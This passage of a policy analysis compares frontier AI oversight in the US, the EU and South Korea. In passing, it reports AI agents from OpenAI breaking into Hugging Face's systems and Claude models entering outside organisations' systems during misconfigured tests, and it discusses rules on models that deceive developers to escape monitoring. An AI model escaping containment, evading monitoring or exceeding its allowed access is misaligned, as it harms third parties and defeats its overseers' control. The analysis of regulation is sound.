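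### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House bodies, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the office that advises the president on science, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few partners that the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the U.S. government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its source also said that Lutnick had spoken to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

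OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that 20 partners would have access at first. Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, OpenAI shared the names of customers and officials gave feedback. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI called the preview a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks and argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

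In this case the government had issued no licence requirement, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, according to Axios' source, so fear of a similar letter can't fully explain its cooperation. The testing framework that Executive Order 14409 called for did not exist yet, and both sides presented the arrangement as a stopgap. Still, someone at OpenAI had very likely thought about what had just happened to its main rival.

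### Is voluntary testing mandatory in practice?

Some critics concluded from these events that the United States already had compulsory reviews under another name. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was creating "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called it an informal one without consistent rules. Their complaint is about control over releases. To show that testing is also mandatory in practice takes a longer argument:

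1. The government can cut off a frontier model at short notice without any new law.
2. It is prepared to do this again to a developer that does not cooperate.
3. Losing a model costs a developer far more than letting officials test it.
4. Letting officials test a model makes a cut-off less likely.
5. So any sensible developer will agree to testing, even though the law does not require it.

The government has shown that it can cut off a model, but it is uncertain whether it can do so lawfully. The first objection is that the June letter rested on export law, which gives officials no power to demand a test and does not restrict Americans' access. A developer with a working nationality check could have kept its domestic customers. But building such a check and winning a lawsuit both take time, so a company can lose weeks of business even if the law is on its side. Legion's case was a week old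 when the controls ended.

The best evidence that officials would impose such controls again is Kessler's answer at the July hearing, when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler came very close to a threat, saying companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the pathway in the June order. On the other hand, the government dropped the Anthropic controls after 18 days, and Rozenshtein noted reports in June that it had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable abilities.

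Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, at a valuation above $900 billion, a few weeks before the letter arrived. That gave it a strong reason to avoid another shutdown. A test that runs for up to 30 days alongside the final work on a model is a minor burden by comparison.

The claim that testing makes a cut-off less likely is the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it spent the weeks before the launch testing the model's safeguards with the U.S. government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups. The letter still came three days after the release. In the government's version, which Rozenshtein relates from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. If Sacks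 is right, Anthropic got into trouble for ignoring a finding, so the episode is better evidence that developers must act on what officials find than that they must let officials test their models.

Another objection is that the letter did not follow from any defined review. Officials had published no threshold that Fable 5 had crossed and no procedure for appealing, so a developer can't know how to avoid a similar letter. It is odd to call a system mandatory when nobody has written down what it requires, but the uncertainty can make companies more compliant. A developer that doesn't know the exact rule can't do just the minimum, and may agree to a great deal, including requests that have little to do with safety, which is a large part of what worries the critics.

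The objection that Executive Order 14409 rules out licensing is less persuasive, because the order leaves the government's export-control powers alone.

The argument is wrong about the law, since the government would have no legal basis to fine a company for declining a test, but it largely captures the pressure on companies that sell models with advanced hacking abilities worldwide. It is close to literally true for Anthropic, because Lutnick made cooperation on its future models a condition of lifting the export controls. The pressure is much weaker on developers that publish their weights for anyone to download, because export rules generally exempt software that is already widely available and a government letter could not recall copies that people have already downloaded.

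Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government relies on such blunt tools because there is no trusted, standard process. Anthropic also called for a process in its statement on the day of the letter, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with transparent and fair procedures.

### What the states require

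State laws impose clearer duties than any federal measure, but the duties mostly concern paperwork. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains that because companies know most about their own models, the law lets them design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a way to check their claims. The state does not test models before their release.

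SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments;
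- send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally;
- report serious safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a shorter report on each model.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. But the penalty also applies to a developer that breaks its own published framework. If a company's framework says that biologists will test a model's knowledge of pathogens before release, the company breaks the law by skipping the test, even though no law required the test. The company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.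 It can also write a vague framework from the start, which is presumably why Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the required level of detail as one of the main choices that California still faces.

The law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most reportable incidents must also involve actual harm. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents killed or injured no one, so it would probably have to qualify under a separate category for models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. Whether it did would depend on what the agents did to avoid OpenAI's controls and how a lawyer read the clause.

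SB 53 requires developers to describe the role of outside evaluators in their assessments, but it does not require an audit. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* mentions bills on AI audits that California legislators took up in 2026. An auditor could check whether a company followed its framework, which outsiders can't judge from published reports.

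New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers much the same companies as SB 53, with the same training and revenue thresholds for large developers, which must also publish a safety framework. The act requires incident reports within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office to oversee developers within the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. New York may therefore come to supervise developers more closely than California, where the attorney general has to bring a case.

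Illinois modelled its SB 315 on the same approach and added audits, which start in 2028. The companies in the White House Accord promised to hire auditors by a date more than a year earlier, but the Accord, unlike SB 315, is not a statute.

None of these laws makes a state official responsible for approving a model before release. They do give the public and the authorities information that the voluntary federal tests don't. A large developer covered by SB 53 must publish a summary of its own assessments and can face a penalty for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

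The state laws may not last in their present form. Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that he thinks hold back AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court to block it. Congress could override the laws directly.

### The bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act comes closest to making the voluntary federal review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reported that it would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations for covered models. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model before first releasing it and before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to submit information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities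 that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so its review would cover more than the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409 does.

The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the NSA missed its deadline.

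American merger law works in a similar way. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and can complete the deal if the agencies don't act in time. But the agencies need a court order to stop a merger, whereas the NSA's recommendations would bind the developer without one. The bill would therefore create something very close to a licence, which the government would grant by default if it missed the deadline. This would protect developers from agency delays, but an overworked agency could also let a dangerous model through before it finished testing.

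Gottheimer thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The FRONTIER Act relies on them much more heavily. Its full title is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, and its number is H.R. 9925 (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would mainly require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

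Policy Gradients explains that the FRONTIER Act would also let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. The power to suspend development could have applied to the July break-in, but officials would first have had to find out about it. The American AI Security Act would not have covered the break-in, because its timeline would start at a planned release.

Other members of the House responded more directly to the break-in, with a bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill would give officials explicit power to do what Lutnick did in June through export law.

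#### The price in state law

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft in June. That draft would have given CAISI a statutory basis and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The executive branch set up CAISI, so a later administration could close it. Independent verification organisations would have audited developers under the Commerce Department's supervision, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws regulating AI models for three years.

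This last provision drew most of the criticism. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it displaced so much state law.

The draft's definitions were broader than the states' in some ways. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft did not require a catastrophe to come from a single incident. Ten linked attacks that each did $150 million of damage might therefore have counted as a catastrophe, while under SB 53 each would fall below the $1 billion threshold unless a court treated them as one incident. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents even if no actual harm had occurred, which would have made it easier to cover a case like the July break-in. But the draft left out the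 states' category for models that deceive their developers.

The FRONTIER Act takes a narrower approach to state law. It would override new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but would generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI. Those three subjects are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the Act's effect on them would depend largely on what counts as new. If the existing laws survived but the states could no longer strengthen them, California could not raise its $1 million penalty, however large the companies grew.

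By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of these proposals, nor the draft SAFE AI Act or the MONITOR Act. The American AI Security Act was still before two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Intelligence. OpenAI had urged members of Congress in September to "act now". Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. In November, Gottheimer was already discussing what the next Congress might take up.

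## European Union: supervision under the AI Act

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required any developer that sells a frontier model in the European Union to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines. Developers do not need the office's approval to release a model. By early December 2026 the office had sent developers several rounds of questions, but the Commission had not fined anyone.

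### How a model comes under supervision

The Act's heaviest duties for models apply only to those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

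The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Act requires this early notice because developers allocate their compute in advance, according to its preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. A developer that commits on 1 March to a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP must therefore notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training lasts into the summer.

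When a developer notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer has to prove this, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. Proof is difficult if the developer notifies before the model is finished, because the Commission wants evidence of the model's capabilities and the developer can only predict them. The exception probably suits models whose training went badly or was so inefficient that they are well behind the best models.

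The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. For example, a small model trained by distillation might use only 10^24 FLOP and still match the best models of the previous year. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size and quality of the training data, compute, test results and the number of users. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

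The Commission can change the compute threshold without the full legislative process. *Recital 111* of the Act calls for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can then cross it with models well behind the frontier.

Companies often modify models that other developers have trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company takes on the original developer's role only if its own training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary customisation uses.

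### What the developer must do

All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models can be exempt from some of the documentation duties, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

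For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming);
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", with possible remedies;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks and theft.

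The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers and copies some files might cause none of these.

Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how much risk is unacceptable. The Code of Practice exists largely to stop developers from running a few dozen adversarial prompts, writing a short memo and claiming to have complied.

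### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice after consulting industry, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary and has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant only for developers of models with systemic risk.

That chapter asks the developer to write a framework that explains how it will judge and control risks. For each model, the developer then identifies the risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable using criteria it set beforehand. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

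For example, a developer's framework might define a level at which a model gives someone without training substantial help in making a pathogen. If a new model reaches this level in tests, the framework might require filters that block such requests and a test of whether users can get round them. If the filters fail, the developer has promised not to go ahead until the risk is acceptable. But each developer sets these limits itself, so a careless company could follow its framework and still release a riskier model than a cautious company would.

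The chapter also asks for independent external evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. This expectation comes from the Code. Article 55 of the AI Act requires testing, but the Act's preamble allows the testing to be internal or external. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, which slightly overstates its requirements.

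#### What reaches the AI Office, and when

Developers that sign the chapter agree to send the AI Office several documents:

- **The framework:** within five business days of finalising it.
- **A report on each model:** by the time of release. The full report can be up to 15 business days late if the developer sends an interim version first.
- **Updates to the report:** when something undermines its conclusions, and at least every six months for a developer's most capable models.
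- **Incident reports:** within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm.

The public could be using a model for fifteen business days, or three weeks, before the AI Office receives the full account of its risks. The incident rules are stricter than the Act in one useful way, because they list cybersecurity breaches separately. A break-in by an AI agent would fit that category much better than it fits the Act's definition of a serious incident.

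#### Who signed, and what it changes

Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the Code's signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta must comply with Article 55 even though it refused to sign the Code. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show that their own methods are adequate. Under its guidelines, the Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and it may send other developers more requests for information. The Commission must also take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

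Signing the Code doesn't guarantee that the Commission will find a developer compliant. The Act reserves the formal presumption of compliance for developers that follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Breaking the Code also doesn't automatically breach the Act, so the Commission would have to show that the same failure breached Article 55. In California, by contrast, a large developer violates the law by breaking its own published framework.

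### The Commission's powers

Article 88 makes the Commission the only enforcer of the rules on general-purpose models, so a developer deals with one supervisor instead of 27 national ones. Under Article 89, the AI Office monitors developers and hears complaints from companies that build on their models. Article 90 covers alerts from the scientific panel. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office has also opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

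The office usually starts by asking for documents. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the records that a developer must keep and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

#### Testing a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* lists two grounds for an evaluation. The office can evaluate a model if the developer's answers were insufficient to judge whether the developer complies. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, and in that case it doesn't have to ask for documents first.

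A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 explains what access means in practice (text in Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). The Commission can ask for the model's source code, weights, and hosting infrastructure. Evaluators can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while they use it. The Commission can demand every level of access the developer's own employees have, and more. The developer may not impose restrictions that seriously hamper the evaluation.

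The Commission can require a developer to supply a model without its safeguards, whereas CAISI gets one only if the developer agrees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, so that the developer doesn't learn the test questions.

The Commission can hire outside experts to run the tests. It checks whether they share owners, staff or funding with a developer or have had a contract with one in the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an expert who does not meet the criteria, but unlike companies under the White House Accord, they do not choose the evaluator.

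#### Orders and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can also require a developer to comply with its general duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

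Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can be fined for breaching the Act, refusing access for an evaluation, ignoring a request for documents, or giving misleading answers. A company with €20 billion in turnover could pay up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a developer with €50 million in turnover, that would be 30% of a year's sales, but fines must be proportionate, so a small developer would be unlikely to pay the maximum.

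Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. The developer can see the Commission's file, with protections for other companies' secrets, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from the date it ended. Steps in the investigation interrupt that period.

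### Release without approval

A developer that has notified the Commission and done its own assessment can launch a model without anyone's approval and without waiting for a reply. The Commission's silence doesn't mean it found the model safe.

When the new powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could evaluate models before release. The Commission may well know about a model early enough to do so, because notification can come months before release. But the developer can release the model during the evaluation unless the Commission intervenes.

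Under the August regulation, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious harm to health, safety or other public interests. It needs a preliminary finding that the developer has breached the Act, so a general worry that the model is dangerous would not be enough.

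This emergency power resembles Lutnick's use of export controls against Anthropic in June, but the European rules set it out in advance, tie it to a breach of the Act, and apply it to the model instead of to users of certain nationalities. A developer can therefore work out roughly how to avoid such an order.

### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information about three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

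According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the office did not name the recipients, and Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Arab48 reported that the recipients included Chinese companies.

It is unclear how binding these letters were. Mondaq describes requests under the Act as formal and legally binding, and Article 91 obliges a developer to supply what the Commission asks for. But Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the office, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's parallel rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer, and the Commission must issue a formal decision to compel a reply. The August letters may have worked the same way. According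 to Virkkunen, the companies did reply to the questions about safety.

#### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave these requests more weight. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the attack began on 9 July and Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The models should have been working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had left them connected to the internet (KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*).

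On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that models could be withdrawn or recalled in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The rules on high-risk uses had not yet started to apply, so "fully" was an exaggeration, but he described the Commission's powers over models accurately.

Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the Commission also convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on models that escape control.

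Virkkunen told the reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had affected Europe. The companies had reported incidents, she said, but the reports were incomplete, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek.

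On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then the Commission had not announced any model evaluation under Article 92, order under Article 93 or fine. Formal proceedings would be the first test of whether the Act covers a model's behaviour before release.

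### Models used only inside a company

Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Constantin reported that lawyers argue this exemption covers the July incidents because both companies were running tests.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing outside the laboratory that a developer runs to gather data on whether a system meets the Act's requirements. Neither company intended its agents to leave the laboratory, so it is hard to call their activity on the internet a test of this kind.

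A Commission official read the Act differently, according to Hardwareluxx, which cites Euronews. The official said the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. This would explain why the Commission asked about European victims. But the exemption depends on when the activity took place, and nothing in its wording ends it when an experiment goes wrong.

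Bloomberg's sources described a more promising argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. Developers clearly have this duty once a model is on the market, and poor containment during further testing could breach it.

That argument works only if the tested model is legally the same as one on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life starts with its main training run, and the developer's later work on it counts as part of the same model. On this view, an experimental version that OpenAI built from an already released model would still be that model, so the exemption for testing before release would not apply. The companies' case would be much stronger for a model from an entirely new training run.

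A model that a company never releases is even harder to supervise. A developer could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and use it only to write its own software and design its next model. Article 55 applies to "providers", and the Act defines a model's provider as someone who places it on the market. A passage in the preamble suggests that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations, even when a company uses them internally. But a preamble helps courts interpret a law and cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

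Even if the Commission won that argument, two of its strongest tools, withdrawing and recalling a model, would be of little use when nobody outside the company has the model. The Commission could still demand that the company reduce the risks, for example by improving the security of its test environments, and fine the company if it refused.

### Models released before August 2025

Under Article 111, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. GPT-5 does not qualify for this grace period because OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. The Commission's requests in 2026 could therefore cover a developer's newer models in full, while its older models still in use had another year to comply.

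The grace period matters less each month as developers retire old models. The Commission's broad view of what counts as the same model helps it with internal testing, but may make the grace period harder to limit. If a company released a model in June 2025 and improved it substantially in 2026 without a new main training run, the company could argue that the improved version is still the 2025 model and has until August 2027 to comply.

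The developer of an open-weight model can update the documentation and publish a safer version by the deadline, but it can't make people delete copies they downloaded years earlier.

### High-risk uses and the Omnibus

The Act requires companies to carry out a conformity assessment before they sell an AI system for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The assessment must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of these uses, the company does the assessment itself. For some products, such as many medical devices, an independent body approved by the authorities must take part.

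If a company builds a recruitment tool on Mistral's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool. If a developer builds the tool on its own model, the AI Office supervises both, according to Mondaq.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to the Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The EU's legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They chose fixed dates, so the duties will start then even if the standards are late again.

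A system already on the market before the relevant start date generally comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies some reason to launch early and change little, even when their systems have faults they should fix.

The Omnibus left the rules for general-purpose models in place and added prohibitions. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban can apply to a general image generator if this output is a foreseeable result of its design and the company lacks adequate safeguards.

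### The main criticisms

Many critics think the system is too slow. The Commission sent its detailed questions about the incidents almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face began, while Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models three days after their release. The Act caused part of the delay, because developers' duties began in August 2025 but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The attack took place during that year, and a lawyer for OpenAI would surely argue that the Commission cannot fine the company for conduct that predates its power to fine.

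Supporters can argue that the EU's slow procedure is fairer. A developer learns what it has allegedly done wrong, has time to answer and can go to court before losing 3% of its turnover. Anthropic had no such chance in June. This argument is strong for fines, which can wait, but weak for a model that could do serious damage within days. In that case, the Commission would need its interim measures, which it has not yet used.

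Other critics, such as Meta in its complaint about the Code, consider the Act too burdensome. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special representative for industrial AI, also listed simpler rules among ways to speed up AI in Europe, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri*. But his proposals concern hospitals, factories and farms, where the rules on high-risk uses are probably the greater burden, and the Omnibus has already postponed those rules.

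Article 55 burdens only the few companies that can afford training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Most of the leading ones already test for dangerous abilities and publish safety frameworks, so following the Code would mean doing more carefully what they say they already do. The complaint about burden is stronger for a smaller European developer whose model crosses the threshold but is less capable than the leading ones. It would need much the same evaluations and reports as Google, with far fewer staff. Raising the threshold would help such a developer more than weakening the duties for everyone.

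The most serious criticism is that the system depends on what developers report about themselves. They choose most of the tests, write the risk reports and decide whether an event counts as an incident. They also cannot report incidents they have not noticed, and Virkkunen conceded in Lisbon that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

She also warned in October that competition might push companies to release products they had not tested enough, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A developer under that pressure has a motive to describe its products' risks favourably.

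The Commission says it doesn't have to take developers at their word, because it can demand their records, hear from whistleblowers and run its own tests with as much access as their employees have. Neither CAISI nor any American state has comparable powers. But the Commission had announced no such test by early December, and only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office has also sought experts' advice on embedded evaluations, in which evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period (European Commission's *Call for participants*). These evaluators could watch the developer's internal tests as they happen, including the kind that went wrong in July.

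## South Korea: developers assess and report under the AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires the developer of a very powerful and potentially dangerous model to assess its risks, reduce them and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT). Developers do the testing themselves and need no approval before release. The duty took effect on 22 January 2026, but the ministry said that month that virtually no model anywhere met the conditions for it, and it put off enforcement for at least a year. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000.

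### An unfinished law

The National Assembly merged 19 bills into one and passed it on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) quotes the chair of the Assembly's judiciary committee, who compared passing the bill to driving off with the passenger doors open and said that amendments could finish it later. Kim Kyung-man, the head of AI policy at MSIT, recalled the same phrase at a briefing just before the Act took effect and said he did not think the law was perfect, according to SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"*.

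MSIT has filled many of the gaps with lower-ranking rules. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that the ministry's notices rank below the president's enforcement decree and above the ministry's non-binding guidelines. The notice on safety assurance matters most for powerful models, because Article 32 of the Act leaves the ministry to specify how developers should carry out their duties.

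MSIT published a first draft of this notice in September 2025. On 24 August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect, the ministry was still consulting on a draft. In its *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, urged the ministry to wait longer. During those seven months, developers had a binding duty to manage risk but only non-binding guidance on how to do it.

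### Which models the safety duties cover

Article 32 applies to what the ministry calls high-performance AI. A model must meet three conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP in total;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it poses a risk of widespread and significant effects on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

It must meet all of them, as both BSA and Digital Today, a Korean news site, explain. Some descriptions are looser. Baker Botts summarised the September 2025 draft as covering models above the compute threshold or ones "otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk, and BSA later writes in its submission that any model above 10^26 FLOP will be in scope. These looser descriptions misstate the law, but they may prove close to how it is applied, because nearly every model of that size uses advanced technology and the third condition is vague enough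 for a determined ministry to apply it to most of them.

The EU applies its heavier duties to any model over the threshold unless the developer proves that the model poses no systemic risk. In South Korea, by contrast, the ministry would presumably have to show that a model was dangerous as well as large.

MSIT chose 10^26 FLOP partly with American practice in mind. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later rescinded, used the same figure to decide which developers had to report to the government, and California's law still uses it.

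#### Does any model qualify?

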